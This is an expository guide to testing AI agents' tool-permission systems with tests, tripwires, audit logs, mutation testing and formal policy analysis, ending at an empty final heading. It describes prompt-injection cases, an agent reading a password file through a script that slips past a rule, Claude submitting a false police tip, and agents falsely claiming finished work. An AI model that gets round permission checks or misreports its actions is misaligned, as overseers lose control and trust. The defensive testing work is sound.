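# Tripwires, tests and audit logs for checking the tool permissions of AI agents

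## What an agent's permission system is and what it means to check one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. A tool call is one request to use a tool with given arguments, such as a request to run a particular command or edit a particular file. The permission system is everything that decides whether a tool call runs. Agents need one because a program with a shell can delete files, read passwords and send data to strangers, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Checking a permission system means finding out whether it allows and blocks tool calls as the people responsible for the agent intend.

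### How a tool call gets its answer

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model only emits a structured request. Other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another request or finishes.

The permission system sits between the request and the operation. It can let the call run, block it, or hold it until a person answers. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result and may look for another way to do the task. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) shows why the decision has to come before the operation. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback in which somebody has planted an instruction (a prompt injection), and the model responds with a database command that deletes a table. Software that only records tool calls would show the deletion afterwards, but AEGIS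 intercepts calls before they run and could stop it.

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, designing a permission system means deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask permission. The system usually has four parts. Written rules match tool calls against patterns, so a developer can let the agent run the project's tests freely but block commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code. A classifier, often a second language model, judges a proposed call and might block an upload of customer records to an unfamiliar website. Human approval means a person sees the command on screen and accepts or rejects it. Isolation limits the agent regardless of what it requests, typically by running it in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks any write outside the project folder.

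*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes all four as used with Codex, the company's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. A second model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the sandbox had permitted an action it shouldn't have, the reviewing model would not have seen it.

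The order of the parts matters too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each tool call against the deny rules first, then the rules that require asking for approval, then the general mode of the session, then the allow rules. Only calls that are still undecided reach the developer's own approval function, which can ask a person to decide. Anthropic warns that a check placed in that function never runs for calls that an earlier step approved. Developers can easily miss this because the check works whenever it does run.

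Instructions to the model are no substitute for any of this. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested models on 200 tasks per condition, offering them tools from two domains but authorising them to use tools from only one. When the system prompt listed the authorised tools and forbade all others, every model still chose some unauthorised ones. Removing the forbidden tools from the options eliminated these choices, since a model can't select a tool it isn't offered.

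### From intent to effect

Intent, specification, enforcement and effect ought to agree. Intent is what the people responsible want the agent to be able and unable to do, whether or not anybody has written it down. The specification is the written statement of what the permission system should allow, block or refer to a person. Enforcement is what the system allows and blocks when it runs. The effect is the change that a tool call makes in the world, such as a deleted file or a submitted form. Intent should shape the specification, the specification should govern enforcement, and enforcement should determine the effect, so a failure can occur at any of these three steps.

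In a hypothetical example, a small software company has a coding agent that may edit its own project but needs a person's approval to edit anything else. The agent may not read stored passwords. The only internet site it may contact is the one from which it downloads packages (ready-made pieces of code).

The main difficulty in getting from intent to specification is translation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that requirements are abstract goals, which nobody can verify until someone turns them into precise specifications. At the company, somebody turns "no reading of passwords" into a rule that bars the file-reading tool from the password file. The agent, stuck on a login error, writes a short Python script that opens the file and prints it. This puts the passwords in the agent's conversation without breaking the rule, which covers only the file-reading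 tool.

In its permissions documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic warns of this gap, saying that a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the software recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. A sandbox can close the gap, but it doesn't replace the rule. According to a support page from the University of Vermont, the sandbox's file limits apply to shell commands and every process they start, but not to the built-in reading tool. Keeping an agent from reading a file therefore takes both a rule and a sandbox limit. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Few of them can have meant to permit everything a Python program can do.

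A permission system can fail even when its written specification is right, because the running system may not enforce it. Suppose the company lists its package site as the only permitted address, but the machine that runs the agent starts without its network filter. The agent can then reach every site on the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which test environments that should have had no internet access had it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe a smaller one. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking because an automatic reviewer had approved the action without notifying them. They also surveyed 21 research proposals for permission systems that users can configure. Eleven of these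 base their specifications on formal methods, but none proves that its running code enforces them, so enforcement still needs testing even where the specification is exact.

An action can also go ahead after the permission system has correctly rejected it. Suppose the invented agent proposes an edit to a colleague's project and the colleague clicks Reject. The software stores the rejection, but the edit goes through because the program that writes files never checks the stored answer. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found that four of the 59 public workflows they could compare acted after a rejection.

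Which link has broken depends on what counts as the specification. If the company's specification were the sentence "the agent may not read stored passwords", the Python script would have shown that enforcement failed. Testers have to decide what the specification is before they check a permission system, because they need a fixed statement to test against.

### Tests, tripwires and audit logs

People check the chain with tests before the agent goes to work, with tripwires while it works, and with audit logs afterwards.

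A test makes a chosen tool call and compares the outcome with a correct answer, whose source is called the oracle. A conformance test compares enforcement with the specification, so its oracle is the specification. For the invented agent, a negative test would try to read the password file and pass only if the system blocks the attempt. It also needs a positive control, a test that downloads a package from the permitted site and passes only if the download succeeds. Without one, a system that blocked everything would pass every test. Teams can run such tests automatically on every change to the rules, a practice called continuous integration. The tests can reveal a break between specification and enforcement. They can also reveal one between enforcement and effect if they inspect the disk or the network afterwards, rather than checking only the decision that the software reports.

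Tests are much weaker at checking whether the specification matches the intent, because the oracle can inherit the specification's mistakes. If the specification overlooks scripts, so does every expected answer derived from it, and the tests pass. *NOMOS* (2026) describes earlier work with part of this structure. A pipeline turns a written policy into code that guards each tool, then regenerates the code until it passes tests that the same pipeline derived from examples written by a language model. The same misreading of the policy can then enter both the code and the tests. The evaluation also scored the pipeline against a separate, handwritten test suite. This helps to the extent that the people who wrote the suite worked from the policy's purpose rather than the designers' reading of it.

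A tripwire is an automatic check that raises an alarm or stops the run when something happens that never should. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches models in test environments. When a model aggressively probes its surroundings, tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it blocks calls, the classifier is also part of the permission system. A simpler tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password that no legitimate task needs.

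If the invented company puts a fake password in its password file and an alarm on any attempt to log in with it, the alarm will sound when the agent tries that password. This works however the agent came to read the file, so nobody has to foresee the Python script. In principle, a tripwire can expose a break at any of the three links, including a hole in the specification that no test writer had thought of. But it does so only if the agent triggers it, and a silent alarm may only mean that the agent never came across the fake password.

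An audit log is a lasting record of tool calls, permission decisions and results that others can check later. OpenAI's logs for Codex include what users typed, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that its filter allowed or denied. AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues, guards against later tampering by signing each record and linking it to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that changing any entry breaks the chain.

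The more stages a log covers, the more it can reveal. The system in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose data without authorisation, stores four versions of the data in each call: what the model generated, what the permission system passed on, what the tool executed and what the recipient got. With all four, a reader can tell violations that the system prevented from those that went through. A log that stores only the decision can't show a break between enforcement and effect. Only a reader who knows the intent can see a break between intent and specification, because the log will record the Python script as an allowed command.

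Many organisations lack a log that would support such a reading. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Two error rates

Of the actions that a permission system should block, the share that it allows is its false negative rate. Of the actions that it should allow, the share that it blocks is its false positive rate. Suppose the invented company tries 1,000 tool calls and knows the right answer for each:

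| | Calls the system should block | Calls the system should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Number tried | 50 | 950 |
| Blocked | 45 | 19 |
| Allowed | 5 | 931 |
| Error rate | 5 of 50: 10% false negatives | 19 of 950: 2% false positives |

The system is right on 976 calls out of 1,000, but a system that blocked nothing would be right on 950, so accuracy alone is not very informative here. The two rates also don't show that 19 of the 64 blocked calls, or about 30%, were harmless, which users will notice. Calls that go to a person fit neither row until the person has answered, so whoever reports the rates has to say how they counted these calls.

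Yuan and colleagues measured six false positives for AEGIS on 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries whose wording resembled an attack. AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had assembled from known techniques. Those 48 weren't a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, a system that misses about 6% of real attacks could still have blocked all of them.

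Neither rate can be calculated from a list of decisions alone. The seven denials in the Codex snapshot might all have been mistakes, and so might some of the 713 approvals. Someone has to supply the correct decision for each request, and the rates are only as accurate as those answers.

### When the agent never tries

Testing whether a permission system works is different from testing whether the agent behaves well, but the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester tells the invented agent to print the stored passwords and the agent declines. The tester learns nothing about the permission rule, since the agent made no tool call for it to check, but the test looks like a success because no password leaked.

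*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested four models with a spoofed record in their context and counted how often each attempted a forbidden call, over 316 to 450 trials per condition. GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. A gate outside the models, which let a high-risk call through only with a valid signed token, rejected every unauthorised attempt. Because Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such attempts, its trials don't show whether the gate would have stopped one. As a positive control, the experiment also tested authorised deletions with the other three models, and between 97.5% and 98.2% went through.

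Testers should therefore count attempted and executed calls separately, and send the forbidden call from a script if the model won't make it. A long period without incidents in real use is also weak evidence that the permission system works. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six of those runs. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth incident from transcripts that the review had missed.

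Misuse is any use of a tool permission beyond what the responsible people intended, whether by the agent or by someone steering it. Some misuse breaks a rule, as when the invented agent contacts a second website although the specification names only one. Comparing the call with the specification is enough to detect this. Other misuse breaks no written rule. The agent could bundle the company's private source code into a package and publish it on the permitted site. It would touch only its own project and contact only the approved address, so the log would show every call as allowed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a real case from 2026, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police under instructions that barred logging in and sharing personal data but not submitting forms. A conformance test can't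 catch such misuse because its expected results come from the same document that omits the necessary rule.

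## Testing written permission rules on every change

Written rules are the easiest part of a permission system to test, because a fixed rule always returns the same result for the same tool call. Prempti, a rule layer for coding agents, is a convenient example because its rules are short text files that anyone can read. It comes from the team behind Falco, an open-source rule engine that security teams use to watch servers for suspicious activity. The team announced Prempti in May 2026 as an experimental project that worked with Claude Code, and planned to add Codex.

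### How Prempti reaches a verdict

Claude Code can run a small program, called a hook, before each tool call. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes a hook that passes the call to an interceptor, which sends it to Falco as named fields, such as the tool, the command, the file path and the agent's working folder. Falco checks the fields against its rules, and the interceptor returns the verdict. Prempti then allows the call, blocks it and gives the agent the reason, or prompts the user to approve or reject it.

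At the invented software company, a rule to protect the password file might look like this:

```
- rule: Block reading the password file
  desc: Keeps stored passwords out of the agent's conversation
  condition: >
    tool.name = "Read"
    and tool.real_file_path = "/home/dev/passwords.txt"
  output: Falco blocked a read of the password file
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
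```

The condition matches any call in which the file-reading tool opens that path. The field `real_file_path` holds the full path after the software has resolved abbreviations and links, so the rule applies however the agent writes the file's name. The tag in the last line makes Prempti block matching calls. With a different tag, Prempti would ask the user, and with no tag it would only log the call.

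According to Falco's guide to writing rules, when several rules match, blocking overrides asking and asking overrides allowing. If no rule matches, the call runs. A mistake that stops a blocking rule from matching therefore permits what its author wanted to block, without an error message. Falco can validate a rule file before it goes live, which catches bad syntax and misspelt field names, but not a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing, such as one that compares a path with the name of a setting instead of its value.

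At launch, Prempti's default rules covered six areas. They monitor file access outside the project folder and can ask about it, and they deny access to the places where passwords and keys are usually stored. Other rules detect attempts to switch off the agent's sandbox, dangerous commands such as mass deletion or sending data out, and tampering with the configuration of add-on tools. The last group covers changes that would outlast the session, such as adding a command that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Falco's guide adds a seventh area, self-protection, which bars the agent from editing Prempti's installed files or running its control program, even to check its status.

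Prempti has two modes. In guardrails mode, the default, it enforces its verdicts. In monitor mode, it evaluates every call and logs the verdict, but lets the call run. Grasso recommends a few sessions in monitor mode first, so that users can see what the agent touches and adjust the rules before enforcing them. This is sensible, but a log from monitor mode can contain a denial for a call that went ahead, so a test that reads only the log would pass in either mode.

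Grasso acknowledges that Prempti monitors only the calls an agent declares, not what the resulting program does. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, Falco receives the commands that compile and start the program, but nothing after that. Grasso also notes that Prempti isn't a sandbox, and that a determined agent might find a route the hook doesn't cover.

Rules that match the text of commands can also fail because one operation can have many spellings. Grasso's example rule, which stops the agent from feeding text straight into a shell, looks for three spellings, while the version from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, looks for seven. Equivalent commands may therefore get different verdicts. To test for this, somebody has to collect the spellings and run all of them, and the list will never be complete.

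### A suite for the invented agent

Prempti includes a health check that sends one artificial event through the system and expects the verdict "allow", according to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*. Passing shows that the system receives events and returns verdicts, but a system that allowed everything would also pass.

Suppose the invented company enforces its limits on the agent with rules of Prempti's kind and a sandbox. Its CI suite begins with a table of tools, targets and expected results:

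| | Tool | Target | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reader | A source file in the project | Allow |
| 2 | File reader | The password file | Block |
| 3 | File editor | A source file in the project | Allow |
| 4 | File editor | A file in a colleague's project | Ask |
| 5 | File editor | The permission rules or this table | Block |
| 6 | Shell | The project's own tests | Allow |
| 7 | Shell | A command that names the password file | Block |
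| 8 | Shell | A script that opens the password file | Allow, but the sandbox refuses the file |
| 9 | Web tool | A package on the permitted site | Allow |
| 10 | Web tool | A page on any other site | Block |
| 11 | A tool that no rule mentions | Anything | Block |
| 12 | File reader, with the rule engine stopped | A source file in the project | Block |

The last column is the oracle, and whoever fills it in should work from the company's intent, preferably before looking at the permission rules. The agent's instruction file is a good source for that intent, because people often write security rules there that no software enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research on such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control. Each security rule in the company's instruction file should become a row in the table unless somebody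 decides that it doesn't need enforcing.

Next, a stand-in for the language model makes all twelve calls, so that none is skipped. The real agent software, hook and sandbox handle them as usual. The password file on the test machine contains a fake password, so a failed test doesn't leak a real one.

For the negative tests (rows 2, 5, 7 and 10), the suite records both the verdict and what happened afterwards. Checking only the outcome can miss a broken rule, because another layer may still block the action. If the rule behind row 7 stopped working, the sandbox would still keep the shell away from the passwords, and a test that checked only for leaked passwords would pass. The outcome is still worth recording because a verdict may not be carried out. The network tests should attempt real connections from the machine the agent runs on, because Anthropic's test environments had internet access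 when they shouldn't have.

Patchwork, a small project that also checks Claude Code's tool calls, shows why the effect matters. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the software had been logging denials without enforcing any of them. It returned each denial in a format that Claude Code didn't recognise, so Claude Code ignored the message and ran the call. The fault lasted from the introduction of the hook system in February 2026 until 16 April, when a developer reading the log noticed a call marked "denied" at 19:55:42 and "completed" one second later.

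Patchwork failed to stop denied calls from running. A test that attempted a forbidden call through Claude Code and checked whether it ran would have caught the fault on the first day. Patchwork had thorough tests of its rules and of the messages it sent, but the developers had based the message format on an assumption about Claude Code, and their tests presumably shared it. This is the oracle problem in its simplest form, because the expected answer was wrong in the same way as the code.

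Positive controls (rows 1, 3, 6 and 9) catch the opposite fault, which is blocking permitted actions. After the repair, Patchwork's developers tried six forbidden actions, and the software blocked all six. A hook that blocked everything would have passed the same test. Positive controls also expose rules that match too much. Falco's guide warns against blocking every command that contains "rm", the command for deleting files, because those letters also appear in "arm64", a type of processor. If the company's test command contains "arm64", row 6 will fail when someone adds such a rule.

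Row 8 covers the Python script that got around the rule on the password file. The test runs the script and checks that the sandbox stops it from opening the file.

Row 11 would fail on Prempti by default, because Prempti allows calls that match no rule. The company has to add a rule that blocks every tool outside an approved list. It will then have to extend the list whenever it gives the agent a new tool, but if it forgets, the tool will be blocked and a developer will complain, rather than the tool running unchecked.

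For row 12, the suite kills the rule engine, leaves the hook in place, and makes a call that row 1 has just shown to be permitted. If the call goes through, the system fails open, meaning that a crash removes the protection. Patchwork's developers had meant their software to block calls after an internal error, but it sent that denial in the same unrecognised format. None of the six tests listed after the repair makes the engine fail. Prempti has a related, documented gap, in which tool calls run unchecked while the user restarts the service to install a new rule. The company should close the agent before it updates the rules.

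CI now runs the twelve tests on every change to the project, including changes to the rules. It should also run them when the company upgrades Prempti, because an upgrade overwrites the default rules. Tests with a live model should run on a different schedule. The software company Red Hat recommends running them nightly because they are slow and cost money. In its example, a test repeats a query eight times and passes if the agent picks the right tool in at least 85% of the runs. That threshold is reasonable for a model's choices, but a permission rule that blocks a forbidden call only seven times out of eight is broken.

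The agent is allowed to edit its own project, where the company keeps the rules and the table so that CI can read them. It could therefore defeat the whole suite by changing a rule and the matching expected answer together, because every test would still pass. Row 5 exists because Prempti's self-protection covers only the installed copy of the rules, not a draft elsewhere. CI should also raise an alarm and hold the change for a named reviewer whenever anyone edits the rule files, the table or CI's own configuration. To help the reviewer see whether the change widens the agent's permissions, a simple check can run every call in the table under the old and new rules and list those that moved from "block" to "ask" or "allow", or from "ask" to "allow".

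### Planting errors to test the tests

Twelve tests may all pass because the rules are right or because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing helps to tell which. A program copies the rules, introduces one error into the copy and runs the tests on it. At least one test should fail. If they all pass, the suite has missed the error, and a person should find out why. The program then repeats this with a different error.

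In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie applied the method to policies that decide who may open which file or record. They defined eleven kinds of error. Some make a rule apply to every request or to none, one swaps "permit" and "deny", and others change how the system resolves conflicts between rules. They produced 906 faulty versions of eleven policies and ran three sets of tests on those versions.

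The best test set exercised 98.6% of the rules on average but caught only 59% of the planted errors. A set of 50 random requests per policy exercised 89% of the rules and caught 47% of the errors. So it isn't enough to check that every rule has a test, although many teams check nothing more. A test can trigger a rule without checking the part that is wrong. For example, it might include a request that meets the rule's condition but none that falls just outside it.

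The tests did worst on errors in how rules combine, catching fewer than 11% of them. Martin and Xie suggest that many of these weren't really errors, because the altered policy may have answered every possible request the same way as the original. No test could have caught such a change. Their tool for finding these harmless changes couldn't handle all the policies, so 59% may understate how good the tests were. The policies were also small, with at most 15 rules each.

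At the invented company, the program plants ten errors:

| Planted error | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the rule against reading the password file | 2 |
| Misspell the tag that makes the shell rule on the password file block | 7 |
| Delete the rule that asks before edits outside the project | 4 |
| Reverse that rule, so that it asks about edits inside the project | 3 and 4 |
| Delete the rule that blocks edits to the permission rules | 5 |
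| Block every website, including the package site | 9 |
| Delete the rule against unknown tools | 11 |
| Let calls through when the rule engine fails | 12 |
| Treat any folder whose name begins with the project's name as part of the project | None |
| Delete an old rule that asks before edits to the permission rules | None |

The suite catches eight errors. Only a positive control catches the blocked package site, and the suite would have missed the misspelt tag if it had checked only for leaked passwords.

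The tests don't catch the folder-name error. The project is in a folder called "shop", and the colleague's project in row 4 is in one called "billing", but no test uses a folder with a name similar to "shop". The error would let the agent edit files in "shop-admin" without asking anybody. A thirteenth row would catch it by trying to edit a file in "shop-admin" and passing only if the system asks first.

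Deleting the old approval rule is different because no new test could catch it. The company once required approval for edits to the permission rules and later decided to block those edits. A block overrides an approval requirement, so the system behaves the same without the old rule. It makes sense to delete the rule after asking its author whether it had another purpose. Martin and Xie similarly regard unreachable rules as a strong sign of a mistake in the policy. If this deletion isn't counted, the suite caught eight of nine errors before the new row was added and now catches all nine.

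Even if the tests caught every planted error, that would be little evidence that the rules match what the company intended. Martin and Xie counted an error as caught when the altered policy answered some request differently from the original, so they treated the original policy as correct whether or not it was. The company's method is better because people supply the expected answers, but a program still creates the planted errors by altering existing rules. No rule at the company covers an agent that publishes the private source code as a package on the permitted site. None of the ten planted errors involves this case, and adding more of the same kind would not change that.

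### Proving a property for every call

The table tests only a few of the unlimited number of possible calls. Policy analysis covers all of them by translating the rules into a mathematical formula and giving it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints on data such as numbers and text. The analyst states a property, for example that the new rules allow nothing that the old rules blocked. The solver either finds a call that violates the property or proves that there is none.

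Only some rule languages make this possible. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, designed the Cedar language for this purpose, leaving out loops and other features that are hard to analyse. In March 2026 it released a service that applies Cedar rules to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks each request against the rules. Customers can write the rules in ordinary language and have them translated into Cedar. Unlike Prempti, the gateway blocks any call that no rule permits.

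Changes that widen permissions can be hard to spot by eye. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Somebody adds a condition to the exception that limits it to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it permits more, because the agent can discount an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked. A test with an order of 250 such items would miss the change, because both versions block it. The analysis classifies the new rules as "more permissive" regardless of which orders the testers thought of.

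The same comparison also finds rules that block too much. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer of a photo-sharing application splits one long rule into three short ones that look equivalent. The analysis shows that the new rules are less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After a correction, the analysis proves that the old and new rules allow exactly the same requests. When each version allows something that the other blocks, the analysis labels them incomparable. The company's alarm should treat that result as a widening too.

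*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that makes this comparison while the agent is working. A language model writes a set of rules for each task, so that an agent summarising emails can't send any. If the agent learns during the task that it needs more tools, the model proposes new rules. But the text from which the agent learns this may contain a planted instruction, in which case the proposal could come from an attacker.

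Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. A call belongs to A(P) if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. A proposed set of rules P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new rules allow no call that the old ones blocked. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. If it finds none, Progent adopts the new rules automatically. If it finds some, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if the new rules also remove other permissions. It follows that between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, whatever the language model proposes.

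In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack, which is an expansion. Later the agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that one recipient, which is a narrowing. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes a rule that allows sending email, the solver flags the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

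On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that experiment Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% doesn't measure the solver's guarantee. The first set of rules provided most of the protection, reducing successful attacks to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person approving them wouldn't face many questions.

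Progent also guarantees only that permissions haven't grown since the last approval, not that the approved permissions were right. If the user describes the task vaguely or approves the wrong expansion, the agent can have too much power even though the proof holds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

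### What a proof assumes about the code around the rules

A proof about the rules applies to the running system only if every call reaches the check and the agent software enforces the result. AWS's gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, and Shi and colleagues warn that installing Progent as a separate program between the agent and outside tools leaves the agent's built-in tools uncovered. Even if a solver had proved Patchwork's rules correct, they would have blocked nothing while Claude Code was ignoring every denial.

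The request must also contain the information needed to decide whether to allow the action. A discount request contains the quantity and the type of product, which the rule checks. A request to run a script contains the script's name, which is the same whether the script formats text or prints passwords. Proofs are therefore much more useful for tools with narrow, well-defined arguments than for a shell. The source of the data also matters. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's status comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The rule can limit the quantity to a permitted range but can't verify that the customer ordered that many.

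*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs that the analysis software translates Cedar into formulas correctly. The proofs apply to requests that fit the schema, which declares the types of user, resource and action that the rules deal with, and they assume that the solver is correct. AWS checks the production code by comparing its answers with those of the proven model on large numbers of random inputs. This is still testing rather than proof, but the proven model is an unusually good source of expected answers. On eight example applications, the solver needed less than 40 milliseconds per question, fast enough to run on every change, and the analysis found likely authoring mistakes in three of them.

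If the invented company wrote its rules in a language that allows such analysis, the solver would be the better way to detect widened permissions. It could also replace many of the planted errors, since Cedar's tools detect rules that can never have any effect, like the old approval rule. But the company would still need rows 8 and 12, and at least a few forbidden calls that go all the way through the agent software, because these test code that the solver does not check.

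### The settings that people really use

CI tests the rules stored in the company's project, but a developer's laptop may have others. Claude Code lets users add their own allow rules, often by clicking "don't ask again" when they tire of a prompt. A settings audit collects these rules from the machines where agents run and compares them with the specification.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an idea of what such an audit would find. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had nearly as broad rules, such as allowing every command beginning with "python". It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote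 a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of all users had written a very broad rule. Either way, many users had such rules, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these people have probably permitted more than they meant to, like the Codex users who let every "python" command run outside the sandbox. The company's CI results would not show this, because all twelve tests run on a clean machine and would still pass.

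An audit can catch it with a fairly short script. For each machine, the script would list any allow rules that let the agent run arbitrary code, any default rules that somebody has switched off, any missing hook, and any copy of Prempti left in monitor mode. Better still, the company could run the twelve tests on the developers' machines with their own settings. The audit can't establish whether a broad rule was a considered decision, or whether the agent has ever used it for something the developer didn't want.

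Permission tests should also record the mode in which each session runs, since the same settings file can have different effects in different modes. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

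## Testing whether an approval or a rejection controls what happens

Row 4 of the invented company's table passes if the system asks before the agent edits a file in a colleague's project. It would still pass if the software ignored the colleague's answer, or recorded a yes and never made the edit. Deng and colleagues test what happens after a person answers, and they found four workflows that acted after a rejection. They don't test whether people read what they approve.

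### The same situation with two different answers

The tester runs the same situation twice, keeping everything before the human decision identical, including the database records and the agent's proposed action. The tester then approves the action in one run, rejects it in the other, and inspects the final state of each run. If the action is to cancel an order, the order should be cancelled after Approve and still active after Reject. If both runs end the same way, the decision didn't control the outcome. The Approve run also serves as the positive control for the Reject run.

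Software testers call this kind of test metamorphic because it checks a relation between two runs instead of comparing one run with an exact expected output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests the approach for agents because the same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time without any change to the software. The approach also makes it easier to judge whether a test passed, since the tester only needs to know which effect the decision was supposed to control, not the best way to handle the customer's request.

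The tester checks the database because agents' reports are unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service tasks from the same family that Deng and colleagues used. In 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. Having a second model judge the transcript didn't help much. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges treated confident language as evidence.

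Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

### Two obligations

Deng and colleagues split the requirement that a decision controls the outcome into two obligations. Refusal safety requires that no rejected action takes effect after the decision, even briefly. An agent that cancels an order after the customer has rejected the cancellation fails, even if it restores the order a second later. Bounded authorization completeness requires the agent to carry out every approved action within a set number of turns, as long as the approval still stands, its conditions still hold and the action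 is still possible.

The second obligation needs some bookkeeping. Let A be the set of actions that the latest decision authorises, and let D be the set of actions that the database shows to be complete. The outstanding work is

P = A \ D,

meaning everything in A that isn't in D. When the run reaches its limit of turns, P should contain no action that is still valid and possible. A customer who approves one cancellation and rejects another creates one obligation of each kind, and the tester checks them separately.

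Two deliberately stupid agents show why both are necessary. One refuses everything and the other executes everything:

| | Approved cases completed | Rejected actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Execute everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

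The first agent would get a perfect score on a test suite with only rejections, and the second would get one on a suite with only approvals.

### Seven unfinished approvals

The other three rows come from the first of the study's three layers, the model's own choice of tool calls. The models worked in a simulated shop where an agent can cancel orders, change addresses and exchange items. In some of the 100 cases the customer gave consent several messages earlier, and in others the consent covered only part of an order. Together the models left seven of 300 approvals unfinished. Deng and colleagues made sure that the missing actions had been possible by carrying them out on copies of the database, starting from where each run had stopped.

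The causes varied. In one run, the model confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked again about the second. In a third, it pointed out a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm, which is arguably good service. The study counts this last case as unfinished but keeps it separate from plain omissions, so seven is a fairly strict count.

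Of a further 3,300 runs, all with approvals, 68 (about 2%) were left unfinished. Restating exactly what the customer had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of 30 tasks. But the improvement came from only three of those tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no benefit. Restating the approval can help find where it gets lost, but it isn't an established fix.

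Nothing between the models and the tools would have blocked a rejected call, so the zeros in the last column reflect the models' behaviour, not enforcement. The models also complied with the rejection in another 72 runs that added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline.

### What zero failures in 100 trials proves

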